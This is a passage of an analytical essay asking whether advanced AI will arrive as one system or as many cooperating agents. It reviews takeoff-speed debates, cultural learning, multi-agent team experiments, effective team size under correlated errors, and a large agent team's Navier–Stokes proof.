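Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which has little to do with science, technology or accumulating knowledge. Even in humans, an individual who passes on knowledge gains little from it, although the group may gain a great deal. A simple and valuable change could therefore fail to evolve for millions of years. AI developers are always looking for more useful systems, so they should find such changes sooner and in smaller steps. Quintin Pope similarly argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humanity's sudden rise had causes specific to evolution.

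Richard Ngo was only partly convinced. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he gave a 45 percent chance that evolution's failure to select for culture was the main reason other animals lack it. He gave 40 percent to the possibility that culture is of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough, and 15 percent to the possibility that the necessary skills are too complex for such animals to evolve. He supported the second explanation with work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately a skill passes from one individual to the next. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is:

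1 / (1 − p)

Learners fail on average once in 10 attempts at 90 percent accuracy, once in 20 at 95 percent and once in 100 at 99 percent. A small improvement in learning can therefore greatly increase what a group retains, even if evolution had already produced every improvement it could.

Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid evolution's mistakes. He put the chance that they will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change at 30 percent, and recalled that the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. One reader replied that Christiano's argument does not require developers to be clever, because AI's usefulness should improve fairly continuously as long as they keep judging AI by it.

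The change in individual brains between chimpanzees and humans may have mattered mainly by making culture possible, which weakens the chimpanzee argument against collective intelligence. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that humans may owe their success to much better group intelligence, through innovations such as language, rather than to much better individual intelligence. Early humans had to develop the ability to learn from others while there was still little worth learning, whereas language models have had thousands of years of accumulated knowledge available from the start of their training. Language models therefore cannot repeat the jump in which culture and the ability to use it grew together from almost nothing, though they could still improve suddenly for some other reason.

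### Which human limits do computers remove?

People need society partly because their brains are small, slow to exchange information, mortal and impossible to copy. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. For each advantage, the table lists the human limit it removes and a difficulty that remains.

| Digital advantage | Human limit it removes | Difficulty that remains |
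|---|---|---|
| Fast input and output: a model can take in several books in seconds | Slow reading, speaking and writing | Experiments and customers still take their own time |
| Fast processing, in sequence or in parallel | Slow thought and the need for sleep | Extra computing may bring diminishing returns |
| Large working memory and the capacity to memorise much of the internet | Small memories, which force people to specialise | Nobody has recorded some of the most useful knowledge |
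| Ability to move between computers | Death, and brains that nobody can upgrade | The system still needs chips and electricity |
| Exact copying of programs and their memories | Years of schooling for every new person | Exact copies share the same mistakes |
| Direct sharing of experience, including changes to weights | The need to explain a skill in words | Sharing changes to weights requires similar systems, and watching another agent's choices may not teach enough |

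In Henrich's model of Tasmania, exact copying would reduce both the learners' usual shortfall (*a*) and the spread of their results (*b*) to zero, so skill would no longer decline even with a single copy. Skill wouldn't rise either, because an exact copy knows nothing that the original didn't. Improvement has to come from what the copies learn once they start doing different things.

Yudkowsky's example of slow human communication is a chess game that Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from five strong players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky estimates that the voters together had about 10,000 times as many connections between brain cells as Kasparov did, but they could exchange only words, whereas AI systems could have copied the best player's skill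 to all the others.

Kasparov's game against the World Team is poor evidence that groups are weak. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, and Yudkowsky added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forum and that this weakened the evidence "substantially". He cited the game again in his reply to Chollet four years later, without that warning. Still, the ability to copy skill directly is a real advantage that no human team has.

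Slow communication may have benefits too. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas because they exchange information so slowly. A person who can say only a few words a second has to work out what matters and what the listener already knows. Machines with fast connections might never need such ideas, or might develop very different ones. Models seem to learn many human abstractions from human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough for problems that call for new ones.

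These advantages weaken the reasons a machine would need a society, but they also make a society of machines more effective. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually evolve much faster than ours, because what one instance learned could spread to millions of others with little loss. They imagine huge collectives of similar instances that constantly share knowledge, and markets of very different specialists.

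### How much of culture fits in one model?

A collective brain spreads knowledge over many people because no one can learn it all. A large language model has learned from much of what those people wrote, so it can combine ideas from biology and statistics without a biologist meeting a statistician. That removes one of the main reasons human invention depends on large, well-connected populations.

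But written culture leaves out a lot, including tacit knowledge, which people can use but have trouble explaining. Yudkowsky himself suggested in 2013 that scientific skill might be partly tacit. China was awarding more PhDs than any other country but did not yet dominate technology. One explanation he considered was that societies know how to produce people with PhDs, while good scientists mostly learn from a few experts who cannot fully explain what they do. If so, a model could read every scientific paper and still miss part of how to do research.

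Written records also miss much of the local, changing knowledge Hayek emphasised, and everything nobody has discovered yet. A model may be able to deduce some undiscovered facts from existing data, but it will have to learn the rest by acting on the world and observing the results.

None of this requires more than one model, since a developer could collect what instances learn in many places and use it to train the next version. Knowledge that people can't put into words might also pass more easily between instances than between people, since a developer can share changes to the weights. The missing knowledge would be a reason to expect many separate systems if companies refused to share their records, or if the next version could not absorb everything its predecessors had learned.

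### Learning without human examples

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, by playing against itself, became far better than any human player in three days. Yudkowsky used this example against Chollet. He argued that Go players inherit centuries of strategy, and that even the most talented person could not rediscover all of it alone, but a single program did so and went further. He added that humanity must also have taught itself by something like self-play, since it had no one else to learn from.

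Self-play worked because the rules of Go are simple and complete. A computer can simulate any number of games, and each one ends with a clear winner, so the program could learn which strategies were good without a teacher. Practice can replace culture wherever results can be checked this reliably.

Mathematics and programming offer similar checks. Developers can reward a model when its program passes a set of tests or when a proof checker such as Lean accepts its proof. AI systems have now gone well beyond their human examples in these fields. Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and faster methods for multiplying matrices. An AI also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could each give a user unauthorized privileges, and it drafted patches for them.

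These systems resemble AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because they begin with human writing and then improve through practice. The checks are part of culture too, since people designed Lean, agreed on the definitions it uses and chose which conjectures were worth proving. Many other activities have no quick or reliable check. A court reform may take years to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it was an improvement. The objection is strong in mathematics and much of software, but weaker in fields where success depends on slow experiments or human judgement.

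### Byrnes's case for a single breakthrough

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has made one of the most detailed recent defences of the single-system view. He argued in 2025 that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which large language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning method repeated about 100 million times. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change in the brain's design. A machine with a similar learning method could likewise work out how to run a business or control an unfamiliar robot, without a separate research project for each task.

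Byrnes thinks language models get most of their power from imitating people, so existing human knowledge limits what they can do. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human-level understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess and other games, and could then continue past it. He guesses that training such a system would take a couple of weeks on about as much computing power as a gaming graphics card provides. Once the approach showed clear promise, reaching superintelligence might take zero to 30 person-years of further research and no more than about two calendar years.

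Such a powerful method could exist even though no one has found it yet. Byrnes points out that people sometimes miss simple and profitable ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. But this gives little reason to expect a method that needs so little computing power. Byrnes says his estimate rests largely on his views about how the brain works, and neuroscientists have not agreed on how the cortex learns.

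The history of human invention also supports Byrnes's argument less than it first appears to. If the same kind of brain invented stone tools and rockets, something other than the brain must explain the difference, and accumulated knowledge is the obvious candidate. Nicaraguan Sign Language, which Byrnes also mentions, is evidence for what a group of good learners can do together, because a community of deaf children created it without an existing sign language to copy.

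His prediction that language models would hit a ceiling looks wrong in mathematics, where the models have proved results that no person had proved. It may still hold for his main test, which is whether AI can found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

Byrnes compares his superintelligence to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking very fast and sharing their thoughts. If one of these minds knew nothing about cryptocurrency, it could spend a day reading and experimenting and end up with more expertise than any person has. His single system would therefore develop something like its own culture, but inside one project and within weeks. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how well AI agents build on one another's work.

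### Do AI agents accumulate knowledge of their own?

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested whether AI agents could pass on what they had discovered. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. Everything stops if the agent takes too long. The agent sees only what changes on the screen and has to work out the rules from that.

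Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent inherited only a note of up to 300 characters from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had reached the single agent's level after about four. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of the benefit of experience, depending on the model.

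A note of at most 300 characters had enough room for the rules. With one written by the world's designer, the weakest model reached the goal 95.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent without a note. A chain did as well as the single agent when each new member received the full record, so changing agents was not the problem either. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. When the writer of each note could read the record of every earlier round, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the worlds where it was largest. A clue that seems meaningless in one round may make sense only beside clues from several others, and the agents in an ordinary chain have discarded it by then.

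Liu modelled the study on an experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. Chains of these players learned about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. The people played different games from the AI agents and had two lives each, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the result shows that the digital advantages are not automatic. When their software passes on only a summary, agents that could share a complete record lose knowledge much as people do.

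Agents can also share information without being told to. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested 13 models in groups of five instances. Each instance had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions and could test only eight inputs per function. In one condition, the instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not mention other agents or tell the instances to use it. Co-author Michael Muthukrishna had earlier helped develop the collective brain thesis.

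Models that did better alone generally posted more messages, though several posted none and only three improved meaningfully. The table shows some of the OpenAI and Google results. Predicting the average value every time would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Model | Messages per group | Change in score with the board |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 | Little or none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | About 28 | +0.113 |
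| GPT-6 Astra | About 35 | +0.104 |
| Argon 4 | About 29 | +0.314, from 0.629 to 0.943 |

Eichhorn and colleagues also varied the conditions for some models. Those that used the board to learn from others posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and posted least when each agent could run the most tests itself. Theories of human social learning predict both patterns, since other people's information is most useful when it is relevant and hard to get on one's own. In another test, without a message board, some frontier agents began communicating after finding a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder.

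Part of the improvement may come from having more data. When all five agents worked on the same functions, they could pool up to 40 observations of each instead of eight. A single agent with 40 observations might have done as well. The experiment therefore shows that capable agents can recognise and use what others have found, but not that they accumulate knowledge over generations.

Experiments over longer periods have given mixed results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game about giving resources to others. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. These are old models, and the way they invent new strategies could have caused the changes even without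 selection.

Researchers also often build part of the cultural process into the software. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose rules and vote on them, and the system announces the winning rule to everyone. This lets researchers study how rules affect cooperation, but the agents did not have to invent voting or find a way to preserve the result.

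*TerraLingua* (2026) places agents in a simulated world where they can leave artifacts for others to use. Some populations extended earlier artifacts and formed institutions, while others collapsed or stopped developing. Lasting development required a combination of environmental pressure, limits on what each agent could think or remember, and shared artifacts. Intelligence, creativity and larger scale were not enough by themselves. If limits on individuals help produce culture, removing them could make agents more capable but give them less reason to build on one another's work.

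### Which parts of the analogy survive?

Much of the case for human collective intelligence rests on weaknesses that machines need not have. Machines do not need a large population to preserve a skill, because a developer can store the skill and copy it exactly. A single model also does not have to specialise merely because there is too much to read. The limits on what one person can know are therefore weak evidence about how many AI models there will be.

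The need to explore does carry over. A system can't learn what an experiment will show just by thinking fast or copying perfectly, and many instances can try more things than one. They also need a reliable way to keep what works, as Liu's chains show. Individual ability matters for machines too. Only some of the models in Eichhorn's experiment benefited from the message board, just as chimpanzees benefit much less than children from a human demonstration.

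It is less certain whether machines need the variety found in human groups, or how far copies of one model can supply it. If different instructions and experiences make the copies varied enough, one developer could reproduce most of the benefits of a society with a single model. Otherwise, independently trained models will have an advantage that adding copies can't provide.

Human history cannot settle that question, partly because groups do not always become more intelligent as they grow. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a response to Evans's essay, Petter Holme points out that human societies also produce collective stupidity, and that science seems to get less from each additional investment. He recommends that researchers stop arguing from analogies with human society and study how groups of AI agents behave.

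The analogy with human culture supports a future with many instances more strongly than one with many models or owners. Yudkowsky told Chollet that it matters little whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently when seen from the outside. A million copies that explore different problems, pool their discoveries and answer to one developer would confirm that intelligence is collective, but would also closely resemble the single system Yudkowsky had in mind.

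## Do many AI agents together achieve what one cannot?

A million copies of a model can get far more done in a day than one copy can. It is less obvious that they can solve a problem that one copy would never solve, however long it worked. That depends on whether the task splits into parts, how the agents communicate, how similar their mistakes are, and whether anyone can recognise a correct answer.

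### Four kinds of team

Suppose four agents must search 400 pages of contracts for every clause that lets a supplier raise its prices. In an independent team, each agent reads 100 pages and a program joins the four lists. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the pages, checks the results and asks for corrections. A decentralised team has no orchestrator, but its members write to one another, so the agent that finds a definition on page 12 can tell the agent reading page 300 that a word there has an unusual meaning. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its members can also write to one another.

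Communication prevents some mistakes, but writing and reading messages takes time and computing power. An orchestrator in charge of 100 agents needs 100 lines of communication. If all 100 wrote to one another, they would need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Information also gets lost, because a single agent has its whole history in one record, while the members of a team pass on summaries. This is how the agents in Liu's chains lost much of what earlier ones had learned.

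Until recently, people usually decided in advance how a group of agents would be organised. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had expected managers to design teams of agents as carefully as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he calls that expectation a mistake, because newer agents can work out how to organise themselves.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

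Adding agents usually adds computing power, so a team may win only because it has more of that power. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025), removed this advantage by giving teams and single agents the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. (Junsol Kim, who led the study of simulated debate, was in a different group.) Yubin Kim's group compared single agents with all four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Using the same model within each comparison also let them hold members' ability constant, which studies of a general factor in human groups could not do.

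The six tests covered financial analysis, web research, office work, software engineering, command-line tasks and a planning game. The table shows how teams did on three of them.

| Task | Kind of team | Change from a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Centralised | +80.8% |
| Web research | Decentralised | +9.2% |
| Planning game | All four kinds | −39% to −70%, with independent teams at the bottom |

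These are relative changes. If a single agent succeeded on 40 percent of tasks, a gain of 80.8 percent would raise that to about 72 percent, and a loss of 70 percent would lower it to 12 percent.

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In the planning game, each step changes what is possible at the next. If one agent uses up the wood, another agent's plan to build a table fails. Each agent in a team also had only a share of the total budget, which left less for thinking through a long sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues say the smaller shares also explain a weaker result on tasks with many tools, such as office work with 16, because each agent had too little budget to use the tools well.

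*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. These dependencies limit how much time a team can save. Suppose a task has 100 steps of one hour each. If no step depends on another, 100 agents can finish in an hour. If the longest chain of dependent steps is 20 steps long, the task takes at least 20 hours, however many agents work on it. If every step depends on the one before, extra agents save no time.

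Once a single agent got more than about 45 percent of a task's problems right, adding agents tended to make the result worse. Gains must shrink somewhat as the single agent gets better, because an agent that succeeds 45 percent of the time can improve by at most 122 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time by at most 11 percent. But this limit doesn't explain the losses. Kim and colleagues attribute them to coordination overhead, which stays high when there is little left to improve.

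The 45 percent figure is an average from a statistical model, not a fixed threshold. The model explained about 37 percent of the variation in performance, although it predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of held-out configurations. Individual AI models have also improved greatly since 2025. That removes much of the reason to use teams on the easier tests, but developers can give teams harder tasks instead.

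The way teams were organised affected how far mistakes spread. Independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, because each agent's work went into the final result unchecked. Centralised teams amplified them 4.4 times. These figures describe errors in the record of the agents' work, not wrong final answers, which could not multiply 17 times on tasks that a single agent already fails half the time.

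Comparing agents on an equal budget is the right test for someone deciding whether to spend a fixed sum on one agent or five. It can't show what happens when a developer has more money than one agent could usefully spend. A single agent produces text at a limited speed, and it may stop making progress long before the money runs out.

### How many independent agents is a team worth?

Another problem with teams of copies is that their members tend to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one family than from interviewing ten strangers.

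Suppose N agents each estimate the same quantity and the team takes the average. Each agent's error has variance *s*², a measure of its typical size. The correlation *r* between any two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always make the same one. The variance of the sum contains N terms of *s*², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

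s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of M fully independent agents would have a variance of *s*²/M. The effective team size is the value of M that makes the two variances equal:

Effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 30 agents with a correlation of 0.5, this is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. For 10,000 agents with a correlation of only 0.05, it is 10,000 / 500.95, or about 20.

| Correlation (r) | 5 agents | 30 agents | 10,000 agents | Upper limit |
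|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | 10,000 | None |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*. Halving the correlation doubles it, but adding agents never raises it.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured effective team size for groups of up to 30 agents. The effect is named after Max Ringelmann, who found in the early twentieth century that people pulling together each pulled less hard as the group grew. The agents first answered a question alone, then revised their answers twice after reading what the others had written.

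On hard multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics, logic and accounting, 30 debating agents gave no more varied answers than one agent. Agreement between the agents was already about 0.97 before they debated, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, so debate was not the main cause. On mathematical word problems, where agents could write any number, debate raised agreement from 0.51 to 0.78, and the effective team size levelled off at about 1.8. When agents revised their answers without seeing relevant answers from others, a team of 30 had an effective size of about 6.

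Debate improved accuracy, but mostly because it made agents reconsider their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some agents only their own previous answer and others a set of answers to unrelated questions. Reconsidering alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate did no more than 3 points better or worse. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking each agent to reconsider its own answer.

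Thirty agents that all give the right answer have very little variety, so low variety is not always a fault. Variety can also be useless, as it was on the word problems, where agents that worked separately gave many different wrong numbers and made the team look more diverse than it was. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions, the effective size reached a ceiling with or without debate.

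Among the changes they tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. They built teams with equal numbers of agents from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Ministral. An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose copies of one model have a correlation of 0.5, while agents running different models have a correlation of 0.2. In a team of 30 with ten copies of each model, every agent has nine close relatives and 20 more distant ones:

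30 / (1 + (9 × 0.5) + (20 × 0.2)) = 30 / 9.5 = 3.2

That is better than 1.9 for 30 copies of one model, but still far below 30. The finding is a reason to expect many different models, whereas most arguments from collective intelligence support only many instances, which could all be copies of one model.

The three models in the mixed teams had only seven or eight billion weights each. The largest open model in the study had 32 billion, and the only check on a commercial system used a light version of Google's Gemini. The questions were also short and involved no tools. Stronger models might reason in more varied ways, or they might agree even more because they are right more often.

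Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some evidence that stronger models behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents starting work on a game gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety when agents have different histories and run on different companies' models. Nobody knows how much more, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

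### What a reliable checker changes

Effective team size measures how much a team gains from averaging or voting. If someone can test every answer, the team needs only one correct answer instead of a majority, because testing will identify it.

If each of N independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2 percent chance of success. If one hundred agents each try once, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one solves it. Typically, two would have the right answer. If the team had no way to check answers and took a vote, any three agents that gave the same wrong answer would outvote those two.

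Correlation still matters, but now the harm comes from problems that no agent can solve. Suppose the model lacks a necessary idea on half of such problems and never solves them, while on the other half each attempt succeeds 4 percent of the time. The average success rate is still 2 percent, and the correlation between attempts is only about 0.02. Yet the chance that at least one of 100 agents solves a problem falls from 87 to 49 percent, and 10,000 agents could raise it only to 50. A checker can't supply an idea that no agent will ever have. To find it, the team needs new information, a different model, or a way for agents to build on one another's partial results.

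The checker must also be very reliable, especially on harder problems. If it accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, then 100 attempts at the first problem will produce about two correct answers and one wrong answer that passes. On a problem ten times harder, with a success rate of 0.2 percent, five out of six accepted answers will be wrong.

Lean comes close to the ideal, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. Agents can also check intermediate results in Lean and build on them without inheriting one another's mistakes. An orchestrator that reviews the members' work offers similar but weaker protection, which is consistent with centralised teams amplifying errors less. Business plans and government policies have no equivalent check, so success in mathematics is a poor guide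 to how well large teams of agents would do with them.

### The Navier–Stokes team

The most famous result from a large team of agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point they would no longer describe a real fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it.

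Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century. While solving the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". In a post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that all the text OpenAI's agents wrote, including their work on other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, but the agents ran on an unreleased model whose real costs may differ.

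The agents could communicate within their own group, but OpenAI's staff directed the groups. The staff asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had received guidance of this kind.

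The staff also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that such a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force. Encouraged by this, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further trained version of the model became available, it replaced the one the agents were using.

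More agents, a better model, and human direction could each explain much of the success. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have had to give the same problem and the same total computing to one agent and to a group of 100. The Euler result suggests that the number of agents was not the only factor, because a group one-hundredth as large solved a related problem in about half the time, though that problem may have been easier for the model.

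The project is also weak evidence for a society of different systems, because at any given time the agents ran on one company's model and worked toward goals set by that company. It shows what many instances of a model can do, which is consistent with general AI arriving either as one system or as a collective.

### Did the agents find the method themselves?

A dispute over credit makes it harder to say how much the agents discovered. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been using AI models on related problems for most of a year. On August 15 they made a breakthrough on the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They announced it 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own result, according to Quanta Magazine. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that the two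 were using a specific method on a related problem, and that OpenAI denied all such allegations.

Buckmaster argues that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to turn to outside forces within a few days, because almost nobody else was taking that route. He does not claim to know how OpenAI's model found its proof. He credits the basic programme to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

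OpenAI has a plausible answer to that argument. The official problem comes in four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI assigned all four. It also states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. It acknowledges that a rumour prompted the project. It also wrote that it was unlikely, but could not be ruled out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster wrote that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them.

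Even by OpenAI's account, the agents had outside help. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is useful in itself, because it suggests that current methods can solve it. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an undisclosed flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to find it. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

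If Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished ideas had reached the model, the agents would deserve less credit for choosing the approach. They would still have had to get from the Euler equations to Navier–Stokes, which the pair had not yet done. So the proof is good evidence that a large group of agents can complete an extremely difficult argument, and weaker evidence that it can think of a new approach unprompted.

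### Coordinated and independent agents at Anthropic

Anthropic made a more direct comparison on a smaller scale. It gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the projects' code.

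With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens against 3.2, but roughly half of the 266 were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core code.

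The coordinated agents therefore gained mainly from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, or they might all have searched the same places. The coordinated agents did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to be the better approach in the future. Still, they missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so the two methods together found more than either did alone. The model also mattered, as a coordinated team using Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found only 41 flaws.

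When agents search for flaws, one that misses a flaw does not spoil the others' search. Anthropic also had teams of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, where every part has to work with the others. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and action too fast for a person to follow. It made little difference whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, assigned them to teams, or appointed one agent as chief executive.

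The models did differ in how they worked together. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, agents often proposed conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. The share of proposals that made it into the game fell steeply as the teams grew from 10 to 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Newer models may therefore waste less effort on coordination than those in the equal-budget experiments of 2025, but working together smoothly did not give them the taste to make a good game.

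A third experiment tested whether teams could combine what their members knew. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option. Each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these facts combined favoured the right option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, but groups running other models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time, less often than random guessing would.

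Human groups often fail in the same way, because they discuss what everyone already knows. For AI, the simple remedy is usually to give all the documents to one agent. A team has to overcome the problem only when there is too much information for one agent or when the information's owners won't share it.

### More speed or more intelligence?

Writers disagree about what large teams of AI agents can achieve. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, argues that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together rather than in what each can do alone. The futurist Ramez Naam argues that more agents add speed more than intelligence. In his view, they finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models will make repeated breakthroughs unless agents become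 much better at dividing up hard problems, though he cautions that there is less experimental data than he would like.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent on the team therefore wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the four worked at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as having one agent use three to five times as many tokens. In general, N agents perform as well as one agent that uses N^λ times as many tokens as each of them, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7.

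If this pattern held for 10,000 agents, together they would perform as well as one agent using 100 to 630 times as many tokens. Most of the extra work would be wasted, as Naam's argument implies, but the benefit would keep growing as agents were added. Effective team size, which measures independent evidence about one answer, stops growing at 1/*r*. Ord's estimate instead covers overall performance, which can also improve when agents divide the work or try different solutions.

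The experiments support Naam in some cases but not all. When searching the same code for security flaws, coordinated agents found about as many per token as independent ones, so running more of them mainly meant finding flaws sooner. Teams did worse than one agent in the planning game and at combining scattered facts. In financial analysis, however, teams solved more problems with the same total computing budget, so they gained more than speed. But most individual agents in that study were much weaker than current ones, and a stronger agent might manage the whole analysis alone.

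The Navier–Stokes proof is the hardest case to classify. The agents did a century of work in four days, which is certainly a gain in speed. It was only a gain in speed if a single agent could have done the same work in sequence, keeping track of thousands of failed approaches and trying new ones for a hundred years without getting stuck. If no single agent could have done that, the team solved a problem that was beyond any of its members. Even then, one proof can't refute a claim about repeated breakthroughs, especially when people chose the problem, passed ideas between the groups and upgraded the model partway through.

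In practice, a large enough gain in speed can matter as much as a gain in intelligence. Nobody would wait a century for one agent to finish a proof, and a better model would probably have solved the problem long before then. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, is not sure how much the limits of teams matter while individual models keep improving so steadily.

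## Will capabilities build up inside one project or across many?

A large team of AI agents could achieve more by working on AI than on mathematics, because its discoveries would improve the agents themselves. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether such gains would put one project far ahead of all the others. MIRI later published the debate as a book.

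### A few insights or many tools?

Yudkowsky thought a small project might find a few deep insights into how intelligence works and build an AI that could improve its own design. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Most layers made little visible difference. But once each fission set off slightly more than one other on average (about 1.0006), the reaction grew by itself, doubling roughly every two minutes. An AI project might likewise look unremarkable until it passed a threshold, then leave its competitors behind within weeks or hours.

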